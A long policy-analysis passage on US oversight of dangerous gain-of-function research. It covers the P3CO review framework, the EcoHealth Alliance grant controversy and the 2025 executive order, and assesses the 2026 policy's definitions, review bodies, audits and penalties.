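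The profession has not been uniformly defensive since. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2020) said that the pandemic had supported some arguments on each side and that scientists needed to rethink their approach. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop of scientists with differing views. The participants found that research on infectious agents was necessary and that the disputed experiments made up a very small part of biology. Outsiders who knew less about the field could easily have written too broad a rule.

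These are good reasons to give experts a large role, but knowing how likely an accident is does not entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. In *UW flu research is important and safe*, West and Yoshino defended the work at Wisconsin by pointing out that "there is no such thing as zero risk". That answers a demand for perfect safety, but it does not settle who should choose the acceptable level of risk. Casadevall, Imperiale and the philosopher Don Howard argued in 2014 that the knowledge such experiments produce could be valuable enough "to warrant our risking more than we otherwise might", though most of the people who would share that risk had no part in the argument.

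Experts can also make their judgements hard for others to check. At a National Academies workshop, Fouchier told Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Bad numbers can mislead, but without any numbers the public has to take the expert's word.

Scientific freedom is a stronger argument against censorship than against funding rules. As Selgelid noted, a government that declines to fund a study does not forbid it, and so needs less justification than one that suppresses the results. It would be reasonable for scientists to estimate the risks and benefits and for a publicly accountable body to decide which risks to accept. But scientists' estimates are in dispute, so that body would also need advisers with no stake in the research.

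### Judging societal consequences

The executive order of May 2025 made the ethical question part of the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The work had to seek one of seven listed outcomes and be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". NIH told the scientists it funded to identify such work themselves. Their institutions' biosafety committees had experience with the listed outcomes, but no earlier policy had required them to judge consequences for society.

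In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) drew on their experience of federal review boards to propose how committees could assess the risk to society. Reviewers would first select proposals by their expected results, regardless of the pathogen. A second assessment, separate from the biosafety review, would determine whether the consequences for society were serious enough to count the research as dangerous. Reviewers would use questions from the Belmont Report about who benefits, who bears the burden and whether a safer alternative exists. They would also apply the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's requirement that research have a peaceful purpose.

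The proposal's most important feature is its starting assumption that containment may fail. Reviewers would ask whether society could accept the release of the altered agent given the expected benefits. Delarosa and colleagues argue that no earlier oversight system was built on this assumption, and that the NSABB gave escape too little attention because it relied on existing safety rules. Under their approach, a laboratory could not avoid the reviewers' question by claiming that an accident is almost impossible.

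But if reviewers consider only what would happen after a release, they treat a laboratory that might fail once in a century the same as one that might fail once in a million years. The result could be close to maximin, which also tends to reject valuable work over a remote danger. A sensible version of this approach would assume a release to identify experiments that need closer scrutiny, then consider the probability of failure before the final decision.

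The proposal also does little to widen participation. Delarosa and colleagues want a multidisciplinary ethics review, perhaps by a separate board, and consider clear criteria essential to public trust. But they ask life scientists to develop those criteria and propose no seats for laypeople or other countries. They expect that a federal ethics review based partly on the weapons treaty could extend to privately funded research, which earlier rules had left out. That would protect people from more of the dangerous experiments, but they would still not be asked for their consent.

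## Case-by-case review under the P3CO framework

The P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight) framework, which HHS adopted in December 2017, replaced the funding pause with a review of individual proposals. Scientists could again seek government money for experiments that might create a more dangerous virus, but a panel of federal experts would examine the plans first. The White House had recommended that other departments set up similar reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, only HHS did so, and only HHS reported funding such research. By July 2025 its panel had reviewed four projects.

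### From proposal to award

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) applied to pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent, if the resulting pathogen was both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans.

Besides natural viruses, the framework excluded surveillance such as sampling and sequencing, and work on developing and producing vaccines, including making strains that grow unusually well. These exclusions applied even if the work changed how easily a pathogen spread or how ill it made people.

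A proposal first went through NIH's ordinary scientific review. If it did well enough for NIH to consider funding it, staff had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. At NIAID, the institute that funded most research of this kind, a programme officer identified possible cases and an internal committee decided which to refer. According to GAO's 2026 report, an applicant whose work fell within the framework could proceed to the department's review, change or remove the experiments concerned, or submit a new proposal.

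The HHS review group received a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. HHS wanted the group's members to cover biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics, public health, and drug and vaccine development, among other fields. The group could find the research acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only if the researchers changed certain experiments or took extra precautions.

The group only advised the funding agency. According to HHS officials cited in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the National Security Council had determined, while the White House was drafting its guidance, that only the funding agency could award the money and attach conditions to it. The agency therefore made the final decision, reported it to HHS and the White House science office, and enforced any conditions. It could require a different experimental design, stricter containment, evidence that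 existing drugs or vaccines would work against the altered pathogen, or a plan for communicating the results. GAO checked the two awards that NIAID made after a review and found that their terms matched the group's advice.

### The eight criteria

The review group judged each proposal against eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
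3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. Reviewers expect the researchers to communicate the results responsibly and lawfully.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
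8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The review group was to recommend against any proposal that failed one of the framework's criteria. On paper, this was stricter than Selgelid's ethical criteria, under which a study's strength in one respect could make up for a weakness in another. But the framework did not specify how large a benefit would justify a given risk, so reviewers could apply the same criteria and reach opposite conclusions.

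The fourth criterion required reviewers to compare a proposal only with safer methods that could answer "the same question". This kept the narrow test that Lipsitch and Galvani had criticised in HHS's earlier rule for bird flu. The third criterion allowed reviewers to ask whether other work would bring a greater public health benefit, but did not require them to.

HHS listed six values for the ethical criterion: avoiding harm, doing good, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship. It did not say what to do when they conflicted, as scientific freedom and avoiding harm are likely to do in this field. It also did not mention the consent of the people at risk or give them any part in the review.

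### Four projects

HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) coordinated the reviews. The table follows ASPR's public list, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Year of referral | Subject | Review group's advice | NIAID's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
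| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with the changes as conditions; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | Part of a programme of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other work; support ended in March 2021 |
| 2024 | Mainly enhanced-pathogen work | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

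NIH had first approved the two 2018 projects on scientific grounds in 2013, and during the pause their funding had gone to other experiments. The review group found that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. It recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

Official accounts of the 2019 project conflict. HHS stated on an earlier version of its page that the review group had found the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with additional precautions, and that NIAID then chose to fund alternative approaches. NIH gave GAO a similar account. HHS now states on the page that the group found the work unacceptable as proposed. Both versions may describe the same advice, since work that needs more precautions is not acceptable "as proposed", although the framework treated conditional approval and refusal as different recommendations. If the earlier account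 is right, the group did not recommend against any project until 2024, and NIAID was more cautious than the group in 2019.

Four reviews in more than seven years could mean that very few scientists wanted to do such work. The pause had applied to only 21 studies, although it covered some research that the framework did not. CDC and FDA told GAO that they did not typically fund research with enhanced pathogens.

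Some filtering also happened before referral. If a researcher dropped a risky experiment at NIAID's suggestion, the department's count would not include it, even though the framework had worked as intended. Other researchers might never have applied after seeing colleagues wait three years for the pause to end. NIAID may also have interpreted the rule narrowly and kept relevant proposals from the review group.

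The count alone does not show which of these explanations is right. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by its dual-use rules. Most of them probably did not involve making a pathogen more dangerous, so that figure is not a count of missed cases. The explanations would be easier to judge if NIAID published how many proposals its committee considered, how many applicants changed their plans, and why the committee decided not to refer the rest.

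### Referral and secrecy

The review group could examine only what a funding agency sent it, and all four referrals came from NIAID. The White House guidance had said that departments should place their reviews in offices that did not report to the head of the agency component proposing to fund the research. The department's group met that standard, but NIAID's own committee decided which projects reached it, so the institute could decide that a project it wanted to fund needed no outside review.

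The words "reasonably anticipated" gave that committee a lot of discretion. One expert told GAO that they could mean an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not to result, while others might take them to require certainty. Under either reading, an experiment with a 20% chance of producing such a pathogen would not go to review. For a virus that could kill millions, even a much smaller chance seems to justify one.

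HHS and CDC officials agreed that the framework's wording was subjective and that more clarity would help, while NIH officials considered it well defined. However, NIAID, an NIH institute, had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of referring a proposal. The guidance is evidence against the suspicion that NIAID tried to refer as few proposals as possible, but it also suggests that the framework was not clear enough on its own.

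HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of the reviewers, or explain how they applied the criteria. The group's chair told GAO that its members were HHS officials with suitable expertise and that confidentiality protected them. Some agency staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. Officials also wanted to protect applicants' unpublished ideas and let reviewers speak freely. Francis Collins had given the second reason in a statement from NIH (2019), adding that the public could look up projects once NIH had funded them.

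These are good reasons to withhold names and some scientific details, but not to withhold a summary of the reviewers' expertise or a short account of why a project met the criteria. NIH already publishes the selection criteria and rules for its ordinary grant reviewers. Collins's assurance also does not cover projects that NIH refuses to fund. The public knows least about the 2024 proposal, the only one NIAID rejected outright, because ASPR does not release information about unfunded work.

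### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The most controversial grant of the period never reached the review group. In 2014 NIAID began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. Part of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

In May 2016, during the pause, EcoHealth reported that its partners in Wuhan had already built two SARS-related chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from more than one virus. EcoHealth wanted to test how well they infected cells and mice carrying human genes, and to build others related to MERS. NIH staff asked whether the pause applied. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, later sued for their emails and published an account in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

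EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that the pause did not apply because the viruses were "SARS-like" and not SARS. He said the main virus used had never been shown to infect humans, and that earlier research suggested the chimeras would not be more harmful. He cited another recent study but, according to U.S. Right to Know, left out its conclusion that viruses in this group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

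A programme officer asked more than a dozen colleagues whether they had concerns. One branch chief thought the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause", and several others had no objection. A deputy director asked whether the money was going to China. After NIH had sent its approval, the deputy director also asked whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate clearance. Another official suggested that the select agent rules might apply but then decided that the work "should be OK", and nobody checked with CDC, which enforces those rules.

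In a letter of 7 July 2016, NIH said the pause did not cover the experiments, but it told the researchers to stop at once and notify NIAID if any chimera showed tenfold growth. Officials had therefore allowed for a result they did not expect. They relied on the researchers to report it, however, and NIH did not directly oversee the laboratory where the work was done.

One chimera was far more infectious in the mice than the original virus and at times exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disclosed this in its fifth-year report, which reached NIH in 2021, about two years late.

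The P3CO framework had replaced the pause by then, but NIH said the grant fell outside that too. NIH told GAO that the bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens because they had not been shown to infect people. It also said it did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in humans. The first reason was about the starting viruses, although the definition concerned the virus that resulted. H5N1 had not spread between people before the ferret experiments either, and concern about what it might become had prompted the review process. NIH's case therefore depended on its second reason, a prediction about people that a result in mice could cast doubt on but not disprove.

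Critics think NIH broke its own rules. Richard Ebright told U.S. Right to Know that officials had approved "reckless research" in "clear violation of the Pause". Daszak and Fauci both testified to Congress that the experiments did not meet the pause's definition of covered research. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly told a House committee that the project met neither the pause's criteria nor the framework's. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make SARS viruses more dangerous in mammals, so the dispute depends on whether a SARS-like virus counts as a SARS virus and on what officials should have expected in 2016. Officials made this difficult judgement in a few emails, relying largely on assurances from the organisation seeking the funding.

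Later federal findings dealt mostly with supervision. NIH halted the grant in April 2020 and later said EcoHealth had failed to produce laboratory notebooks from Wuhan. In January 2023 HHS's inspector general found that NIH had not effectively monitored EcoHealth or acted in time on EcoHealth's compliance problems. HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024, saying the organisation had overseen the Wuhan work poorly and failed to report dangerous results promptly. In January 2025 HHS debarred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. EcoHealth has since closed. None of these actions settled whether NIH should have sent the experiments for review.

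### The disputed origin of COVID-19

The grant became a political issue because COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan. The chimeras that EcoHealth reported in 2016 did not cause the pandemic because, as even U.S. Right to Know acknowledges, they are too different genetically from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. That does not rule out an accident involving some other virus, and nobody has proved either a laboratory accident or natural spread from animals.

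Official assessments of the origin of COVID-19 differ. In a US intelligence summary declassified in June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory-related incident, and the CIA was undecided. In January 2025 the CIA said a research-related origin was more likely, but with low confidence. An expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested the virus spread to people from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it needed.

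Congress's investigators have not settled where the virus came from either. GAO noted that a House subcommittee's 2024 report raised the possibility of an accident involving gain-of-function research, but drew no conclusion of its own about the origin. The faults in NIH's handling of the grant would matter even if the virus came from an animal market, because officials did not know in 2016 how the experiments would turn out.

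### Boston University's chimeric virus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted the results of infecting mice with a chimera of the original SARS-CoV-2 strain and Omicron. The chimera killed 80% of the mice, while Omicron alone caused only mild illness. The university pointed out that the chimera was less deadly than the original strain, which killed all the mice infected with it.

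Both comparisons were accurate. The framework's test was whether researchers had enhanced "a pathogen", but it did not specify which parent to use as the baseline when a virus had two. In mice, the chimera was much more virulent than Omicron and slightly less virulent than the original strain. Neither comparison shows how it would have affected people, many of whom had some immunity by then.

The university said that its biosafety committee and the city's health authorities had approved the experiment, and that it did not need NIAID's clearance because it had paid for the work itself. The scientists had acknowledged NIAID's support in their paper, but NIAID said they had not told it about the experiment beforehand. If the university was right about the funding, P3CO did not apply, because it covered only proposals being considered for HHS funding.

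The select agent rules did not apply either. Since November 2021 they had covered certain chimeras of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus. GAO reported that CDC added these after an official at one institution voluntarily told CDC about planned research. The Boston chimera contained no material from the older virus, and SARS-CoV-2 itself was not on the list. CDC had left it off because listing it would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories fighting the pandemic with inspections, registration and reports of every positive sample. The law let CDC waive such requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days.

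CDC's reason was sensible, but its approach left the rules weakest for a virus already known to cause pandemics. A rule for dangerous experiments with SARS-CoV-2, separate from the rules for possessing it, could have closed much of this gap without slowing diagnostic tests.

### The 2023 reviews and the virologists' reply

Two official reviews of the framework appeared in January 2023. One, by GAO, compared it with five standards GAO had used for nuclear safety and other fields in which accidents are rare but serious. It found two shortcomings: HHS could not be sure that it was reviewing all the relevant proposals, and its process was not transparent. GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and publish non-sensitive information about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. These changes would have left referral decisions with the funders and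 the review group's advice non-binding.

The NSABB went further on 27 January, when it approved a new set of recommendations with minor changes, as Dev reported in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*. The requirement that a pathogen be both highly transmissible and highly virulent had come from the board's 2016 report. The board now thought that this emphasis "could result in overlooking some research", according to Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, and wanted the definition to include pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible. COVID-19 had shown that a virus with a death rate below 1% can still be catastrophic, because it can kill millions if it infects billions.

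The board also proposed removing the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, PharmaNewsIntel reported. Under the 2017 rules, an experiment could be exempt from review because of its purpose, even if it produced the same dangerous virus as an experiment that needed review.

Many virologists feared that the changes would cover too much research. In a commentary published the day before the vote, 150 of them warned that cumbersome rules would lead to "unwarranted constraints on pandemic preparation and response" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, told the board that more regulation could interfere with efforts to track the bird flu then killing millions of chickens. But the American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body, supported the board's work on revising the policies (*ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity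 Oversight Framework*, 2023).

Lakdawala's concern was reasonable, because an outbreak can change before a committee can meet. But collecting and sequencing a natural virus does not enhance it, so most surveillance would have fallen outside the definition even without a special exclusion. Later laboratory experiments on the samples were harder to classify. A quick preliminary check could have separated these from routine work if officials had published clear examples and answered within days. With only the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to guide them, cautious scientists might have submitted far more work for review than necessary.

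HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's two recommendations about the framework, and in March 2025 its officials told GAO that they were still working on them. By December 2025, eight years after the framework began, HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated" or published the information about its reviewers. It did act on a third recommendation in June 2023, when CDC sought legal authority for more flexible select agent rules during outbreaks.

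## From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace the P3CO framework with broader review, but it never took effect. A year later President Trump ordered officials to produce a new policy within 120 days and suspended dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. The new policy took nearly 15 months and bars federal money for research that officials would previously have reviewed case by case.

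### The 2024 policy

Before 2024, officials oversaw dual use research of concern and enhanced pandemic pathogens under separate policies, although one experiment could fall under both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the White House science office combined the two policies into one. The combined policy covered risks to farming, food supplies, the economy and national security as well as public health.

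The rules would have required special review for more studies, but were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Research that recreated extinct pathogens would have received the closest scrutiny. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

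Another weakness of the policy was that funding agencies such as NIH would still have decided which experiments needed the department's review (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). The same arrangement had let NIAID's own committee control what reached the P3CO reviewers.

Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May, so nobody found out how well the policy would work.

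### The executive order and the suspensions

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or better able to cause disease. The research also had to involve one of the outcomes listed in the order and be capable of significant consequences for society. Trump told the science office to stop funding such work in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries with inadequate oversight. Work in the United States would be suspended at least until a new policy was ready. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed an immediate ban on federal funding, and some critics of the research were disappointed that Trump had not adopted the ban.

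Ebright called the order a "major step". Lipsitch supported it more cautiously, and other scientists thought its wording was so vague that it could stop valuable, low-risk studies, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote that the older policies the 2024 policy was meant to replace still applied.

On 7 May, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. On 18 June, it announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end or suspend existing support. A University of Maine summary shows that the notice also covered collaborations in which no money changed hands. Researchers had until the end of June to report whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

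In July NIH announced it was suspending funding for 40 experiments. Almost nobody liked the list, which included studies of bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public and arguably did not meet the order's definition, but hardly any virus research. The 2014 pause had applied only to viruses.

Ebright accused NIH's virology programme officers of having "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report projects, and said dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, reported that Baric's MERS experiments were missing too. The omissions are hard to explain if officials applied the definition consistently, but they don't prove that anyone set out to defeat the order. Officials may have judged that these projects would not make a virus more dangerous, or they may have relied too heavily on researchers'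 own reports. In 2014 NIAID could start by searching its files for three named kinds of virus, but in 2025 staff had to judge consequences for society across all infectious agents and toxins, with little guidance and only a few weeks.

The White House missed the 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, said there was no practical reason for the delay. NIH had let him go in August, along with Edward Hammond, another adviser who favoured strict limits. Nickels told Britschgi that the internal arguments were about "how much does the public get to see" and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

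Ebright feared that the White House would restrict only research in China and other countries of concern. He thought the same experiment was just as dangerous in the United States. The final policy restricted research in the United States too, as he had wanted.

### What the government will no longer fund

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier rules on dual use research and enhanced pathogens. The U.S. Government defines dangerous gain-of-function research by what an experiment might do, and no longer relies mainly on lists of pathogens. An experiment meets the definition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

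1. The agent becomes more harmful.
2. It overcomes useful immunity or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists drugs or other measures that normally work against it, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It infects different species or different tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An extinct or eradicated agent exists again.

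The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, or trade losses after the release of a crop disease. Information can also count if publishing it would cause serious harm. Without this second condition, the seven outcomes would cover much of ordinary biology. For example, adapting a virus to mice to test a medicine changes its host range, and a study of drug resistance may produce a resistant microbe.

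An experiment that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, with the same possible consequences, is potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund this work only after the independent third-party review body has checked that the ban does not cover it.

The difference between the two categories is therefore partly a matter of probability. The U.S. Government explains that an experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident of it, but a possible but highly unlikely result does not count. This standard is clearer than the P3CO framework's "reasonably anticipated". An experiment with a 20% chance of creating a pandemic virus could have escaped review under the old wording, but should now at least reach the review body.

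But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned work from work that needs review. Reviewers might disagree about whether a 20% chance is substantial. Experts might also call a 1% chance highly unlikely and exclude the experiment from the policy altogether, however deadly the virus.

### The footnote about benefits

The ban is not absolute. In a footnote to the words "significant negative societal consequences", the U.S. Government notes that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, and says this potential benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". The formal definition repeats this instruction.

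Reviewers under P3CO first decided whether a project involved an enhanced pathogen, then whether its benefits justified its risks. The footnote makes that weighing of benefits and risks part of the first decision. If the possible benefit is large enough, an official could conclude that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the ban would not apply. The footnote doesn't specify how large or how likely the benefit must be, or who should weigh it, although the researcher classifies the project first.

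The exception makes sense because Gryphon Scientific had found that some research on drug resistance and on animal models was critical for developing treatments, and a literal ban could have stopped it. The footnote mentions only countermeasures, not better surveillance or basic knowledge, which were two of the main benefits claimed for the ferret experiments. Wain-Hobson is probably right that the policy prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, though an applicant could still argue that such work would lead to a vaccine.

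The footnote favours an experiment because of its purpose, as does the P3CO exclusion for vaccine work, which the NSABB wanted to end in 2023. The purpose is a reason to value the experiment more, but it would not make a laboratory accident any less deadly.

### Who checks a proposal

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Any institution whose research could fall into these categories must confirm that the researcher's answer is correct and appoint an official contact to certify its applications. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal analysis, stresses that institutions must check all their life sciences research, including projects that nobody had thought risky.

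If a project may be covered, the researcher works with an institutional review entity, a local panel of at least five people with relevant scientific expertise. Members must have no conflict of interest in the research they review. The panel helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, then a full assessment and a safety plan if an agency is considering funding the project. It checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

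Institutions are "encouraged" but not required to include members of the local community on the panels. Five scientists from the university that wants the grant could meet the requirements, as long as none of them had a personal stake in the project. People living near the laboratory might have no say in the review, and people in other countries would have none. The panels don't have to publish their minutes, whereas NIH has required research institutions' existing biosafety committees to post theirs since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

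The national review body has a wider membership, which must include officials and outside experts in fields such as medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and public health. Its members' names must be provided, along with confirmation that they have no conflicts of interest. HHS had kept the names of its P3CO reviewers secret. The new body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations. All funding agencies will use it, whereas HHS was the only department to set up a P3CO review.

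The body is only partly independent, because funding agencies establish it and government officials sit on it. It can only make recommendations, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision. The body should normally finish its review within 90 days, or within 30 if agency heads request a faster one for an emergency or for national security. The text offers no waiver of the ban on either ground, so those who wanted a national security bypass seem to have gotten only a faster review.

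### Audits and penalties

Most projects will never reach the national body because their researchers will attest that the rules don't apply. The body may randomly audit up to 25% of these attestations each year. At 25%, a researcher who wrongly made this attestation on four proposals would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75^4). At 5%, the chance would be about 19%. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none of them.

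Even a modest audit rate could mean a lot of work. If all 1,008 grants that NIAID issued in fiscal year 2013 had carried a negative attestation, auditing a quarter of them would have meant 252 checks for that institute alone. By comparison, the P3CO group had reviewed four projects in more than seven years. To make random audits useful, the government will have to give the body enough staff to read proposals closely. It might also do better to audit virology more heavily than fields where research is very unlikely to cause a pandemic.

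An institution or researcher who breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies must also make compliance a material condition of payment. This could expose institutions to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception. The P3CO framework had relied mainly on the terms of individual grants.

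The penalties can apply to someone who fails "to recognize and report" an unexpected dangerous result, as well as to someone who lies. That gives researchers a reason to watch their experiments carefully, but it may discourage honest scientists from admitting they noticed a problem late. Aviation's no-fault reporting system encourages pilots to disclose mistakes by protecting them. The government could similarly promise leniency to researchers who report late but voluntarily, while keeping the full penalty for concealment.

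### One proposal under the new rules

Suppose a university team wants to test a drug against a bat coronavirus that has never infected people. The natural virus doesn't make mice ill, so the team proposes to adapt it to mice first.

The team is seeking the fifth outcome, a change in the species that the virus infects. Whether the project is banned therefore depends on its possible consequences for society. The lead researcher might conclude that a mouse-adapted virus would be no more dangerous to people and attest that the rules don't apply. The university's contact would certify the answer, and NIH would check it. If NIH agreed, the national body would probably never examine the project unless the project happened to be chosen for an audit.

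A more cautious researcher would take the proposal to the university's review panel. Together they would estimate what could happen if the virus escaped, and count the possible drug as a benefit. If NIH wanted to fund the project, the researcher and the panel would prepare a full assessment and a plan that might replace the original virus with a weakened strain. The national body would then decide whether the revised experiment fell outside the ban and send NIH its recommendation.

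Suppose that NIH awards the money, and six months later the adapted virus unexpectedly starts spreading between mice. If this might make the work dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours. NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance a similar instruction in 2016, but a report disclosing an unexpected result reached the agency about two years late. The new policy adds a fixed deadline, a local panel that must check on the work, and the threat of losing all life sciences funding.

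If the same team had no drug to test and only wanted to know whether the virus could adapt to new mammals, the footnote about countermeasures would do little to support its case, even if the experiment and its dangers were nearly identical. NIH would probably have to refuse the money.

### Objections to the policy

Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as reported in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The bat coronavirus example supports him. Citing the same policy text, a lenient official could accept the first researcher's negative attestation, and a strict one could ban the project because the team intends to change the virus's host range.

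Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, saying the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research of all kinds. Wain-Hobson replied that NIH had no reason to discourage research it funds. He may be right about the motive, but a policy can discourage useful work even if nobody intends it to. Scientists outside the scope of the 2014 pause reportedly stopped work because they feared it might apply to them, and the 2025 suspensions included low-risk projects. Researchers have even more reason to be cautious when they could lose funding for five years.

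The American Society for Microbiology also objected to the broad definitions and heavy penalties. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the country invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they could not stop someone from misusing a published method. The 2014 accidents also happened at well-equipped government laboratories.

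Wain-Hobson dismissed the society's complaint about breadth because most of the seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report, a 2004 study of dual use research. But under the earlier federal policies, an experiment with one of these outcomes could go ahead after review, so a mistake in the wording meant only extra paperwork. Now the experiment may lose its funding, so the wording has to be more exact.

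He had better reason to welcome the duties that the policy gives researchers. They understand their experiments better than programme officers do, and having to write down the risks before applying could make them reconsider. But they also want the grant. Peter Daszak knew the Wuhan experiments better than the NIH staff who questioned him, which was one reason they relied on his assurances. The attestation will help only if someone with no stake in the project checks enough of the answers.

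NIH director Jay Bhattacharya offered a much more demanding standard in the *Wall Street Journal*. Wain-Hobson quotes him as writing that Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear chain reaction only after calculating that the chance of blowing up Chicago was zero. Bhattacharya promised that federally funded researchers would now "take the same care". Virologists can't do the equivalent calculation. Fouchier's and his critics' estimates of the risk from accidents in the same kind of laboratory differed by a factor of about 40 million, and much of the disagreement concerned human error, which no physical law can rule out. The policy also doesn't require zero risk, since it allows some potentially dangerous work after review.

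*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a working paper published on 2 September 2026 by the policy research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. RAND intends the criteria to help both human experts and AI systems review proposals. Shared criteria would address Lipsitch's complaint more directly than banning more or less work would. Two agencies should then reach the same answer about the same experiment, and a researcher could predict that answer before spending months on an application.

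Fixed criteria may not fit new kinds of research, which is why the NSABB preferred general principles in 2016. A researcher might also design a project to fall just outside a precise rule. Agencies could reduce both problems by publishing worked examples, with reasons, alongside the criteria and adding to them as the national body decides new cases. They would still have to choose how much risk is "substantial". That choice depends on how much danger the public should bear, which a technical framework can make explicit but cannot determine.

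### What the government had done by mid-November 2026

Counted from 20 July, the main deadlines are as follows.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies establish the national review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance, and officials publish lists of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up review panels, appoint contacts and begin training; agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts |

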